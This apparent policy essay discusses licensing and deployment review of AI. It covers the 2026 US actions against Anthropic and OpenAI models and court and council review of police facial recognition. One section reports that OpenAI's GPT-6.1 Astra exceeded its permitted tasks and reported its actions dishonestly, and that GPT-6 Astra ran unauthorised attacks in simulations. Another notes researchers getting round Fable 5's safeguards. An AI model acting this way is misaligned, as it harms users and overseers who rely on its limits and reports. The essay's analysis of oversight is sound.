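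Large companies can bear the burden of licensing more easily, as Sacks complained. One study cited by Guha and colleagues estimated the median cost of bringing a new medicine to market at $985 million. Licensing only companies that already have many users would spare smaller ones, but it might have missed OpenAI, which was fairly obscure before it released ChatGPT. There is also some evidence of regulatory capture in American health care, where states are more likely to require occupational licences if doctors' groups spend more on lobbying.

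This evidence comes from other industries, and some of it supports licensing. Guha and colleagues also found studies in which care improved after states began to license health workers. They would start with reporting of harmful incidents and supervision of private auditors, and would avoid creating an AI "super-agency".

In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) offer the best answer to the shortage of expertise. They would start with broad principles, such as that frontier systems should be safe and secure, have regulators watch closely how each company applies them, and add detailed rules later. They assume that regulators can judge whether a company's precautions are adequate before they know enough to specify the precautions themselves. That seems right, but broad principles give officials a lot of discretion, which American courts distrust when a licence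 affects speech.

### Whether American courts would allow a licence

A *prior restraint* is a government order that stops people from saying something, rather than punishing them afterwards. American courts nearly always strike such orders down. If a model counts as speech, a rule against releasing it without permission could be a prior restraint.

The main precedent concerns Snuffle, an encryption program that Daniel Bernstein wrote in the 1990s as an academic project. Federal law required a licence to export it, and Bernstein argued that this stopped him from teaching and publishing his work. The courts were sympathetic to code that people write for one another to read, but not to the version that only a machine reads. Mark and Scher think a model's weights are like the machine version, because nobody discusses trillions of numbers one by one. The First Amendment therefore probably does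 not protect weights, though it probably does protect the training algorithms, which engineers write and discuss, and the text that people produce with a model. The Supreme Court has never ruled on any of this, and the Bernstein decisions don't bind other courts.

A court could uphold a licensing requirement even if it treated a model as speech. Mark and Scher class such a requirement as an *administrative* prior restraint, which is lawful if the authority has clear standards and decides promptly, the applicant can go to court, and the government has to justify a refusal. Malgieri and Pasquale's plan could fail the last condition because it requires the applicant to prove that a system deserves a licence.

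If the tests target particular content, such as instructions for making a pathogen, the government would have to show a court that it has a compelling interest and a narrowly drawn rule. In 2010 the Supreme Court let the government stop a charity from teaching conflict resolution to two designated terrorist groups, without proof that either was about to attack. Mark and Scher infer that a court could accept restrictions aimed at biological weapons. They are less sure about restrictions aimed at loss of control of AI, a danger some judges may find too abstract.

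Mark and Scher consider approval a sound policy, so a lawyer for an AI company might read the same cases differently. They also present the opposing argument that testing what a language model writes is testing speech, and that training a model to pass the test could change what it says on other subjects.

Administrative law would probably be a bigger obstacle to licensing than the First Amendment. Since *West Virginia v. EPA* in 2022, an agency has needed clear authority from Congress to decide questions of major economic or political importance. No agency has that authority over the release of frontier models in general. The president can't easily grant it either, because the Defense Production Act, which President Biden used to make developers report on their models, exists mainly to secure supplies. Licensing would therefore need a new law. The agency would then have to justify its standard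 for passing a model with reasons that a judge would not find arbitrary, which would be very hard to do for a standard like "safe for general use".

### Counting the tests

Suppose Heron has 200 uses and Larkfield issues 5 versions a year. The authority wants to test each use of each version under 3 conditions: by itself, with tools such as web search, and after fine-tuning. That makes 200 × 5 × 3, or 3,000 combinations a year.

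Suppose one test takes four people ten working days, or 40 days of work, and each person works 220 days a year. The EU's 36 evaluators could complete 198 tests a year if they did nothing else. That would cover about one in fifteen of the combinations for Heron, and none for any other model.

The task is much smaller if the authority tests only for the four dangers on Amodei's list: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. That makes 4 × 5 × 3, or 60, tests a year. The authority could save more time by testing one major version fully and giving the other four a check that takes a tenth as much work.

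| What the authority tests | Tests of Heron a year | Staff needed for Heron | Models that 36 staff could cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every use of every version | 3,000 | 545 | None |
| Four dangers, every version in full | 60 | 11 | 3 |
| Four dangers, one version in full and four briefly | 12 full, 48 brief | 3 | 11 |

Apart from the 36 staff, these inputs are guesses, and some may be too pessimistic. Computers can run many tests automatically, and similar uses can share results. Under approval regulation the developer would also do most of the testing, as drug companies do. But officials would still have to read the results, and at two days each, the 3,000 sets for one model would occupy 27 people for a year. The guess of 200 uses is probably low, since the US government's own inventory lists thousands. However long each test takes, testing 200 uses is 50 times as much work as testing four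 dangers.

The shorter list leaves out nearly all the harms of ordinary use, such as a missed allergy, a misstated legal argument or unfair treatment of job applicants. Maldonado would leave discrimination and surveillance to separate laws on how people use AI, which is reasonable if those laws exist and somebody enforces them. The list would also miss any dangerous ability nobody had thought of.

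Choosing the list also takes judgement. Guha and colleagues doubted that language models added much to the risk of biological weapons, because Wikipedia contained pointers much like those chatbots gave in a widely reported test. That doubt is harder to defend since the developers' warnings of 2025. But a licence for Heron still wouldn't replace controls on laboratories and suppliers, and Guha and colleagues thought those controls might do more good.

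### Which problems deployment review shares

A licence that declares a general-purpose model safe for whatever people do with it is unworkable, because there is no list of uses and so no authority could run the tests. A court would also have trouble finding a clear standard behind a refusal. A licence limited to a few named dangers is still possible, but it would need a threshold that officials revise often, some way to catch distilled models, many more evaluators than the EU has and, in the United States, an act of Congress.

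Deployment review gives each reviewer far fewer combinations to test. A hospital with one use for Heron has 1 × 5 × 3, or 15, a year. But if 500 hospitals each run their own 15 tests, they will run 7,500 in total for that one use, more than the 3,000 that overwhelmed the authority. Deployment review spreads the work among people who understand it, but does not reduce the total. Hospitals could avoid much of this duplication by sharing results, provided they run the same version in much the same way. A hospital that instead buys a general assistant for all its staff has the same problem as the authority, because it must test a model with no list of uses.

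The constitutional problem largely disappears when a public hospital or police force reviews products for its own use, because declining to buy a product doesn't silence anyone. The problem would return if a law stopped a newspaper from using Heron without approval.

Changes to the model are at least as hard for the hospital to deal with as they are for a licensing authority. The hospital depends on its suppliers to report them, has fewer technical experts than a national authority, and can't threaten Larkfield with a fine.

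Rolling review depends on people continuing to check after the first approval, and drug regulation has a discouraging record of this. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of medicines that the FDA approved in 2008. Companies had committed to 85 further studies of these medicines after approval, and five years later they had fulfilled 26 of those commitments. The FDA can take a medicine off the market, but a hospital that wants further tests from Larkfield can usually only threaten to cancel its contract.

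## How the US government controlled individual model releases in 2026

No American statute requires companies to get permission before releasing a frontier model. Even so, in the summer of 2026 the federal government took one company's models off the market, set terms for their return and got a second company to delay a launch. It dealt with each model separately and revisited its decisions within weeks, roughly as supporters of case-by-case review ask, but it did so before anyone had written the rules.

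### Executive Order 14409

In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and let only a select group use it. According to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the announcement began the process that led to Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June.

The order gave agencies until 1 August to set up a classified benchmark to test what a model can do in cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, after consulting other officials, how well a model must do to count as a "covered frontier model". Because the benchmark tests only cyber operations, the definition would not cover a model that could teach a novice to grow a pathogen but was poor at hacking.

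By the same date, the agencies had to design a voluntary framework for developers. A company that joins can ask whether a model still in development meets the definition. If it does, the company can give officials access for up to 30 days before any other "trusted partners" get the model, and can choose those partners together with the government. The order calls for better cyber defences at utilities, small banks and rural hospitals, and early access would let such organisations repair their software before attackers have a comparable model. The 30 days come before the release to partners, so the public could wait much longer.

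Section 3 of the order, as printed in the Federal Register, states that it does not authorise a mandatory licence or "preclearance" for new models. The order also creates no rights enforceable in court, so a developer can't use it to challenge the NSA director's decision. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned that a voluntary scheme could leave gaps if large developers stayed out, the definition was too narrow, or the review was too short to find the risks.

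### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of partners for defensive work, while Fable 5 was for general use. Both use the same underlying model, as Anthropic explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), so Fable 5's safeguards kept the public from using Mythos 5's hacking abilities. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found a way round some of those safeguards.

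Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) gives both sides' accounts of Friday 12 June. An official said the administration spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" without describing it.

The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. It barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign staff, from using either model anywhere in the world. Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationality immediately, so it shut off both models for everyone. Fable 5 was unavailable by about 10 p.m.

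*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, by the law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026), sets out the government's case as David Sacks described it. Sacks said that a trusted partner had shown officials a serious weakness, that they asked Anthropic to fix it or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused. He called the order a reluctant last resort. According to Digital Today, the NSA had reviewed Amazon's findings beforehand, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Amodei that he was making the wrong decision. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* gives another possible reason for the order, officials' concern about Chinese access to Mythos.

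Anthropic called the weakness narrow and minor. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) argued that no developer can make safeguards perfect, and that recalling models over flaws like this one would halt nearly all new releases. The company later tested eight other models, including several of its own older ones and a Chinese one, and reported that all of them could match the most serious result in Amazon's report. More than a hundred cybersecurity leaders made a similar point in an open letter. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a source close to the company denied that Anthropic had ever refused to fix anything.

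This is the marginal-risk test that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend, and Anthropic passes it on the published evidence. The government could reply that if there was one way around the safeguards, people might find others and use them to get at a model that Anthropic itself describes as better at this work than all but the most skilled people. That fear is reasonable, but the letter gave no details, so outsiders can't tell whether officials had evidence for it.

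On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of American organisations, which numbered more than 100 according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, though it also blocks more harmless requests from programmers. The company promised to give the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards, and to provide some of its staff to help with the testing.

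The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, tested both the old and new safeguards. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers found both "extraordinarily strong". If that is accurate, testers in the department that banned Fable 5 thought well of the model's old safeguards.

The order also overrode decisions that Anthropic's customers had made. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warns those customers in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* that moving work to another model may require a fresh review of contracts, data handling and sector rules. If Heron were withdrawn the same way, the hospital would lose its record summaries on a Friday evening, and its staff would have to choose between reading every record in full and using a model they had not tested. CEPA, a foreign-policy think tank, notes that the shutdown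 also hurt cybersecurity workers, whom the June order was supposed to help.

### The delayed launch of GPT-5.6

Two weeks later, on 25 June, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that two White House offices had asked OpenAI to give GPT-5.6 only to government-approved partners at first. This was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. A source said officials made the request because the model had "Mythos-like" capability and they wanted to be sure of its safeguards.

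The limited preview began the next day. OpenAI sent the government the names of customers and got feedback on them, according to Roytburg and Nolan's *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (2026). OpenAI had judged that the model was below the "critical" level for cyber risk in its own safety framework. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) said this kind of access process shouldn't become "the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from cyber defenders and everyone else.

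CAISI then tested the model while OpenAI's engineers stayed in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that OpenAI had the "green light" for a full launch (*Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6*, 2026), which followed on 9 July. OpenAI's Sam Altman described the talks to CNBC as a "collaborative back and forth", according to Fortune (2026), and said OpenAI had made many changes during them.

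The delay of OpenAI's model went much better than the Fable 5 order. It lasted 13 days and came before the launch, so few organisations had to replace anything they had built on the model. OpenAI also had time to respond, because it had been discussing the release with officials since before the order against Anthropic.

It is much harder to say who made the decision. A White House official told Axios, "No such permission is required or granted," and said that companies alone decide when to release their models. But a week earlier, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had written that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", as quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. If nobody in government decided that GPT-5.6 should wait, there is no decision to appeal.

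### How reviewable the decisions were

The order against Anthropic was discrete, in that it had a date, a named department behind it and two named models, but it did badly on the other tests. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* proposes reforms that would have changed most of the entries in the first two columns of the table.

| Test | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 | Atlantic Council's proposal |
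|---|---|---|---|
| Published criteria | None | None | Public definitions of the abilities that trigger review and of how serious a flaw must be |
| Written finding | A letter with no details of the threat | None made public | A finding of broad, ongoing harm, sent to committees of Congress within 48 hours |
| Notice | 90 minutes, by Anthropic's account | Talks for at least two weeks before the preview | A set period before an order takes effect |
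| Appeal | Private talks; another company sued | Private talks | A set process for appealing or narrowing an order |
| Expiry | None announced | None announced | 30 days, unless renewed with new evidence |

The Atlantic Council accepts that some technical details of the NSA's benchmark may have to stay secret. That makes sense, since a company that knew the questions could train a model to do well or badly on them. But companies can't plan for a standard they have never seen, and they need to know how serious a flaw must be before the government orders a recall.

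Anthropic is drafting a scale for this with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It would score a weakness by how much ability it gives an attacker beyond existing tools (marginal risk again), how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. The scale could be useful to a regulator, though the companies writing it also make the products it would be used to judge.

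Under the Atlantic Council's plan, CAISI would carry out safety reviews, and the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, could restrict a model only after a written CAISI finding. This might have changed the result in June, when the administration acted after the NSA reviewed one technique, while CAISI reportedly thought highly of the safeguards as a whole. Both could have been right, but the plan would have required someone to reconcile their views in writing. CAISI would need more money and a confirmed director for this. Companies might also tell CAISI less if their disclosures could lead to an order, so the Council doesn't want the threshold for review to depend on what companies volunteer.

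Some of the details need more work. Nobody had publicly shown "broad, ongoing harm" from Fable 5, so that requirement would have forced the government to wait for attacks to begin, which supporters of licensing most want to avoid. It would be better to require a finding that severe harm was likely. The 30-day limit wouldn't have changed anything, because the government lifted the order after 18 days. Telling Congress within two days probably would have made a difference, since legislators could have asked for the evidence while the models were still offline.

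### Whether this was licensing

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls the result a de facto licensing system. It argues that the president now determines what standards a frontier model must meet, who gets early access and when the public can use it, without explicit authority from Congress. Roytburg and Nolan quote a similar criticism from Dean Ball, who describes an "informal" licensing regime with no consistent rules and proposes private auditors as the remedy.

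The Fable 5 order was clearly a licensing requirement. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it now needs a licence to export something. The GPT-5.6 case is less clear, because no rule stopped OpenAI from launching. The Center argues that OpenAI saw what happened to Anthropic as a warning and acted on it. That may well be true, though OpenAI's talks with the government had started earlier.

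The Center also calls the Fable 5 order a stark contradiction of the promise in Executive Order 14409 not to license models. The White House official who spoke to Axios likewise said that the June order bars mandatory licensing. Both read too much into one clause, which states only that Section 3 doesn't authorise a licence. A later section leaves agencies' existing legal powers, including export control, unchanged.

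It is doubtful that this power covers a chatbot. American law treats the "release" of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. Giving a foreigner Heron's weights would probably count as an export. But a chatbot user never sees the weights, and the Harvard Law Review essay notes that regulators have traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The government could reply that foreign rivals can copy a model by asking it enough questions. The essay answers that the rules also don't count giving a foreigner the machine-readable form of a program as an export, even though a patient engineer can reconstruct the original code from it.

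Commerce also cited a rule about military intelligence in countries such as Russia and China, but barred citizens of every country. Rozenshtein still finds the legal basis plausible, but he notes that in January the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to foreigners' remote use of American technology, which it would hardly have needed if the law already covered such use. The company Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, a week before the government lifted the order.

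The Center's larger worry is favouritism. The government could secretly name the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leave out the Democrats, or hold back a company's model while letting through a competitor in which the president's family had invested. The Center has no evidence that either happened, but there was reason for suspicion. The Pentagon had already labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let the military use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare, and Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the Fable 5 order. The request to OpenAI suggests that the administration was worried about powerful models in general, but only Anthropic received a ban. Without published reasons, it is impossible to tell how much of that difference came from politics.

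### The case for acting early

*Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, by the export lawyer Dilyn Loveless, gives the argument in the government's favor that the export rules worked as designed. On this reading, if officials believed that a weakness could give foreigners dangerous cyber skills, the cautious course was to stop access first and settle the technical questions later.

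There is less disagreement about whether the government should ever stop a release than the public dispute suggested. The Center for American Progress, which criticized the action, concedes that it "may have been legitimate" and that another administration might have done the same. The Center wants Congress to consider a temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure and access to the courts. On the day of the ban, Anthropic said it supported a government power to block unsafe releases, provided the process was transparent and based on technical facts.

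The two interventions also led Anthropic to add a filter and OpenAI to alter its plans, and the public got both companies' models within three weeks. It is harder to show that the changes prevented harm, because Anthropic thinks the weakness it fixed gave attackers nothing new.

The case for acting quickly doesn't justify the continuing secrecy. Officials may have had good reason not to describe the weakness on 12 June, when anyone could have exploited it. By 30 June Anthropic had blocked the technique and published its own account. The government could then have released a redacted finding, and the next developer would have known what to avoid.

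### The unpublished framework

On 3 August a White House official confirmed to CBS News that the voluntary framework was complete, but gave no details of its contents (*Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). The White House also wouldn't say who had seen it or when companies would start to use it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). Officials discussed it with leading technology companies on 4 August.

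Some details of the White House's plan for vetting AI models became public. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported that the reviews would not cover cheaper open models. Smaller developers will welcome that, and many of these models may be too weak at hacking to pose much risk. But nobody can recall open weights after release, so an exemption based on cost would be risky if a cheap model turned out to be good at cyberattacks.

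In September a coalition from the left and the right asked the White House to publish the AI review framework. Stan (2026) points out in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that open-source developers had largely missed the preview that big companies got. Companies that have read the rules can prepare for a review months ahead, unlike competitors that haven't. Secrecy may therefore favour large companies even if the rules themselves are fair.

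The framework was still secret on 13 October, when Adam Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covers and whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress article, so the two pieces are one critic's view. The White House accord of September and its December deadlines concern companies' own safety teams and auditors, so a developer can't learn from them what the government will look for when the next powerful model is ready.

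### OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra

In late September, OpenAI held back a model without any public order or request from the government. GPT-6.1 Astra was due in October, and OpenAI expected it to be much better than its predecessor at working without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). On 28 September, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the company had cancelled the launch. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations. One tested whether it stayed within the tasks it had permission to do, and the other tested whether it reported its actions honestly (Kanchwala, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*).

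Jain gave the public more explanation than the Commerce Department had given Anthropic. She announced the decision under her own name and said what was wrong with the model. The company also knew far more about GPT-6.1 Astra than an outside authority could have learned in 30 days, and it acted before anyone outside the company depended on the model.

A federal review might not have checked for the behaviour that led OpenAI to stop GPT-6.1 Astra. Executive Order 14409 calls for tests of skill in cyber operations, and a model that deceives its users or exceeds its instructions isn't necessarily better at hacking than its predecessor. The unpublished framework may cover more than the order does.

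Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, agrees with the decision but doesn't think a private company should make it. The cancellation came just before OpenAI's annual developer event, and some users were already promising to switch to Anthropic's models. OpenAI cancelled the model anyway, but a company further behind might not. The public also has to take OpenAI's word for the test results, and for its assurance that it is working on the faults while it builds new versions from the same base model.

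GPT-6 Astra, the earlier model, stayed on sale. On the day the *Journal* broke the news, Britain's AI Security Institute reported that the model had carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had. It often seemed to recognise that it was in a simulation, but it also attacked targets it had described as real. Under rolling review, findings like these would reopen the decision to release the model, but no American law required anyone to reopen it.

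## Deployment review in policing

Reviewing one police force's use of one system should be easier than reviewing the release of a frontier model. The force knows what the system will be used for, a chief officer is accountable for that use, and the people affected can complain. Judges and city councils were already reviewing police technology before ChatGPT was released. The best-documented reviews made police write better rules, and most of the deployments reviewed then continued or grew.

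### Facial recognition in South Wales

Live facial recognition compares the faces of passers-by with a *watchlist*, a set of photographs of people the police want to find. South Wales Police used it about 50 times between May 2017 and April 2019, mostly at large public events. A legal challenge to two of these deployments reached the Court of Appeal, which ruled on it in *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020).

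A camera on a police van films the street. Software picks out each face, turns it into a set of measurements and scores how closely they match those of each face on the watchlist. If a score passes a threshold, the software alerts an officer, who compares the two pictures and decides whether to send colleagues to speak to the person. Lowering the threshold catches more wanted people but also flags more innocent ones. If there is no match, the system deletes the measurements at once. The force may have scanned 500,000 faces in 2017 and 2018, nearly all of people it had no interest in.

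Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, was near the van on a Cardiff shopping street on 21 December 2017. The force's three watchlists that day held one person suspected of a serious crime, 382 people wanted on warrants, and 536 suspects. The Court of Appeal said this last group was in effect everyone suspected of a crime in the force's area. The system produced ten possible matches, eight of them correct, and police made two arrests. Bridges said he was scanned again in March 2018 outside a defence exhibition, where the system correctly identified someone who had made a bomb threat at the event the year before.

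Bridges lost in the High Court in 2019. In August 2020 he won on three of his five grounds of appeal:

- **Too much discretion.** Nothing clearly limited who could go on a watchlist or where the van could go. One document allowed "persons where intelligence is required", which could mean anyone the police found interesting.
- **A faulty data-protection assessment.** The force had written it on the assumption that the cameras did not infringe anyone's right to privacy.
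- **No proper check for bias.** Public bodies must consider whether a policy might discriminate. The force had not taken reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex. The judges saw no clear evidence that it was biased, but the force's duty was to check.

Bridges won on other grounds but lost his argument that the cameras were disproportionate. He wanted the judges to weigh the effect on everyone who walked past. Because he had challenged two specific deployments and not a general policy, the court considered only the effect on him, which it thought minor. This is a drawback of reviewing uses one at a time, since a small intrusion on each of half a million people may never look serious in any single case.

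### What the force did after losing

The ruling came 32 months after the van's visit to the shopping street. South Wales Police did not appeal, and paused its use of the cameras. The force returned to central Cardiff in March 2022 to test the technology for bias (Jacques, 2022, *South Wales Police to resume trial deployments of live facial recognition technology*). An assistant chief constable said at the time that nothing in the judgment had "fundamentally undermined" the technology.

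In April 2023 the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, found that South Wales Police could run its facial recognition system without discriminating by sex, age or ethnicity at the right settings. Regular use then resumed, according to ITV News' *South Wales Police to bring back facial recognition cameras* (2023). The campaign group Big Brother Watch pointed out that the same study implied bias at other settings. That seems a fair reading, so a later reviewer should check the threshold setting, because an officer can change it.

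The court stopped a deployment for a while and secured a bias test for the public, which the force should have arranged before the first van went out. It also told every other force what to write down.

### The London policy and its limits

London's Metropolitan Police adopted a policy in September 2024 that fills the gaps the judges had found. It allows live facial recognition in three situations: at hotspots for crime or missing people, to protect events and important sites, and where intelligence suggests a wanted person is likely to be. To find crime hotspots, the force lays a grid of hexagons over London, scores each one on three years of crime data, and selects those in the top quarter for the local command's area, according to *The legality of police live facial recognition policy* (Page, 2026). Officers also draw on "operational experience", which the claimants in the next case thought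 too subjective.

In April 2026, the High Court dismissed a challenge to the Metropolitan Police's facial recognition policy in *Thompson and Carlo v The Commissioner of Police of the Metropolis*, holding that the policy set clear enough limits on officers' discretion. Shaun Thompson, a Black community worker, was walking near London Bridge in February 2024 when the system matched him to a photograph of his brother. Officers stopped him and threatened to arrest him when he declined to give fingerprints. The other claimant, Silkie Carlo, runs Big Brother Watch.

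The judges had a narrow question to decide. The claim concerned only the policy, which did not exist until more than six months after Thompson's stop. The claimants did not argue that the policy was disproportionate, or bring a claim under the equality duty that had helped Bridges. The High Court also refused to admit expert reports on the reach and effectiveness of the cameras, because they were not relevant to whether the policy was lawful. A force can therefore win in court without anyone having asked whether its system works well enough to be worth using.

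Page lists other questions the case left open. The force may have used the same watchlist in two places, although it is supposed to compile a new one for each deployment. The judges did not pursue this because it concerned how officers applied the policy. They also declined to consider fixed cameras, calling the subject "speculation". Thompson has said he intends to appeal.

The Metropolitan Police had already attached fixed cameras to lampposts and other street furniture in Croydon, south London, for a six-month pilot that ended in March, the month before the judgment. SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026) reports that in June the force announced it would use them in Soho and the West End by the end of the year. The Dispute Index's *Home Office defends immigration facial recognition; groups object* (2026) describes a further extension of facial recognition,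 to administrative immigration enforcement. The3million, a campaign group for EU citizens in Britain, warned that errors in immigration records could lead officers to the wrong people. The Bridges judgment doesn't cover that risk, because even a correct identification can lead to a wrongful stop if the record linked to the photograph is wrong.

### British law at the end of 2026

Britain still has no statute specifically on police use of facial recognition. The Home Office promises one in *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), published on 4 November. The law would require independent testing for bias and create a watchdog that could, in extreme cases, seek a court injunction to stop a force using the technology. Police could use facial recognition only when they believe that wanted people could be in the area. More than six years earlier, the judges in Bridges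 gave a similar but more strongly worded limit as an example of what the South Wales policy lacked.

William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomed the plan on 17 November but said it lacked detail on how to judge necessity and proportionality, who would decide whether a given technology was effective, and whether the watchdog would have enough money. He had also watched deployments and seen that practice differed between forces. The government had not yet laid the Police Reform Bill before Parliament, but it had already spent £11 million on tripling the number of camera vans.

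There is little evidence of benefit to support an expansion on that scale. More than 470,000 people passed the Croydon cameras and police made 173 arrests, about one for every 2,700 people, including some for rape and kidnap. The Home Office also reports that crime in the area fell by 10.5% on the previous year, but without a comparison with similar places nobody can tell how much of the fall was due to the cameras. It would also help to know how many of the 173 people the police would have caught anyway. On 25 November, nine years after South Wales began its trials, MPs opened an inquiry into whether new police technologies are delivering their intended benefits (Home Affairs Committee, *New inquiry*, 2026).

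### Councils that must approve first

Bridges could sue only after the van had scanned him, but several American cities make the police ask permission before they buy or use surveillance technology. According to *Garbage In, Gospel Out*, a report from NACDL, an association of criminal defence lawyers, the police department usually writes a report on the technology's likely impact and a policy for its use, and elected councillors usually vote on whether to allow it. In Cambridge, Massachusetts, the department must also publish its reports, and the council must discuss them at an open meeting before it votes, according to *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021). Most of these city laws require annual reports afterwards.

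Fidler (2020), in *Fourteen Places Have Passed Local Surveillance Laws. Here's How They're Doing*, found active oversight in seven of the 14 places and none in four. Two other laws were too new to judge, and she could not verify the remaining one. The four inactive places were mostly small and may have bought nothing that needed a vote. Santa Clara County, Oakland and Davis, all in California, had gone furthest, having approved purchases or policies, made departments revise their policies, and completed annual reports.

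Fidler's count is old, and it covers whether councils were using their powers, not how often they refused. A refusal rate would be hard to interpret because a police department that expects to lose a vote may never propose the technology, and a council that approves everything may have won large concessions first. Fidler did find a clear weakness in the information councils receive. Sellers often require police to sign non-disclosure agreements, and only three of the 14 places banned them.

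Councils also need to know what tools their departments already have, because they can't review a tool that is missing from the inventory. When auditors checked whether San Francisco's departments were obeying its ordinance, they recommended changes meant to produce "more accurate inventories", according to the San Francisco Controller's Office's *San Francisco Needs To Improve The Way It Oversees Its Procurement*.

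San Diego is the fullest example of a review that continues after approval. The city passed its ordinance in 2022, after a dispute over streetlight cameras whose use it had not disclosed. The ordinance also required review of police technology already in use, but the city did not finish within the grace period. StateScoop reported that at a council meeting about extending the deadline, one speaker called the process a waste of police time. A local community group supported the extension but was disappointed that the city had not made these reviews a priority.

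Review is much weaker once a technology is in use than when it is still a proposal. By then, officers have built it into their investigations, the city has signed a contract, and refusing approval means taking the technology away. San Diego's police have 500 cameras that read number plates, installed under a five-year agreement worth $12 million. In November 2025 the city's Privacy Advisory Board, a body of appointed reviewers, recommended that police stop using them unless the department adopted dozens of new rules. According to Axios' *San Diego approves continued license plate reader use* (2025), the council kept the cameras and agreed to reconsider their funding after each annual review. Police agreed to "accept or consider" most of the board's recommendations.

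The board has had some effect, although "consider" could mean very little. After it reported on unauthorised access to data from the network, the police issued new safeguards and promised several layers of auditing, according to sdvoice.info. The San Diego Police Department's *Annual Surveillance Report 2025* (2026) credits work with the board for a stricter policy on the plate readers. A single vote at the time of purchase would not have produced these useful changes.

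But the annual reports are a poor basis for deciding whether to keep paying for a technology. In *San Diego Police Department's 2025 Annual Surveillance Report* (2025), the San Diego Privacy Advisory Board complains that the police gave only broad figures on how well each technology worked, that outsiders could not easily verify those figures, and that audits and inspections were inadequate. The board still recommended approving the report, with changes.

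City departments are also the first to decide whether a new tool counts as surveillance technology (Axios' *How San Diego gets surveillance tech approved* (2026)). In 2026 the board discovered that the police had a contract for another product, Flock Nova, that nobody had told it about (Axios' *San Diego privacy board seeks more police tech oversight* (2026)). The council had added exemptions to the ordinance in 2024. The board's chair now wants its members to help decide which tools the ordinance covers. Federal agencies also classify their own uses of AI, and many have used that power to leave systems out of review.

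### Permission for each use in the EU

The EU's ban on live facial recognition by police in public places has narrow exceptions, so the police have to justify every use. Article 5 of the AI Act allows only three purposes. Police may use the technology to search for missing people and victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, or to prevent a terrorist attack or a specific and imminent threat to life. They may also use it to look for suspects in listed serious crimes, such as murder, rape or armed robbery, that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years.

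A country must still pass its own law before its police can use any of the exceptions, and it can make them narrower. If the police start an urgent search before getting the usual approval from a judge or independent authority, they must ask for it within 24 hours. If the answer is no, they must stop and delete everything they collected.

| | South Wales, before the 2020 ruling | London policy of 2024 | EU AI Act |
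|---|---|---|---|
| Whom police may look for | Several groups, including anyone of interest for intelligence | For crime hotspots, five groups tied to types of offence or court orders | Certain victims, missing people, sources of grave threats, and suspects in listed serious crimes |
| Where | Wherever the officer in charge decided | Hotspots, protected events and sites, or where intelligence points | Only the area and period that are strictly necessary |
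| Who decides | Police | Senior police | A judge or independent authority, with a delay allowed in urgent cases |

The EU rule would have prevented most of what happened in Cardiff. South Wales Police made 61 arrests with its cameras before the appeal ruling, for offences that included theft and ignoring court warrants, neither of which is on the EU's list. Whether that is an advantage depends on how much one values those arrests. Under the EU rule, legislators decided in advance which offences justify using the cameras, instead of leaving the decision to a police force and then to a campaigner's lawsuit.

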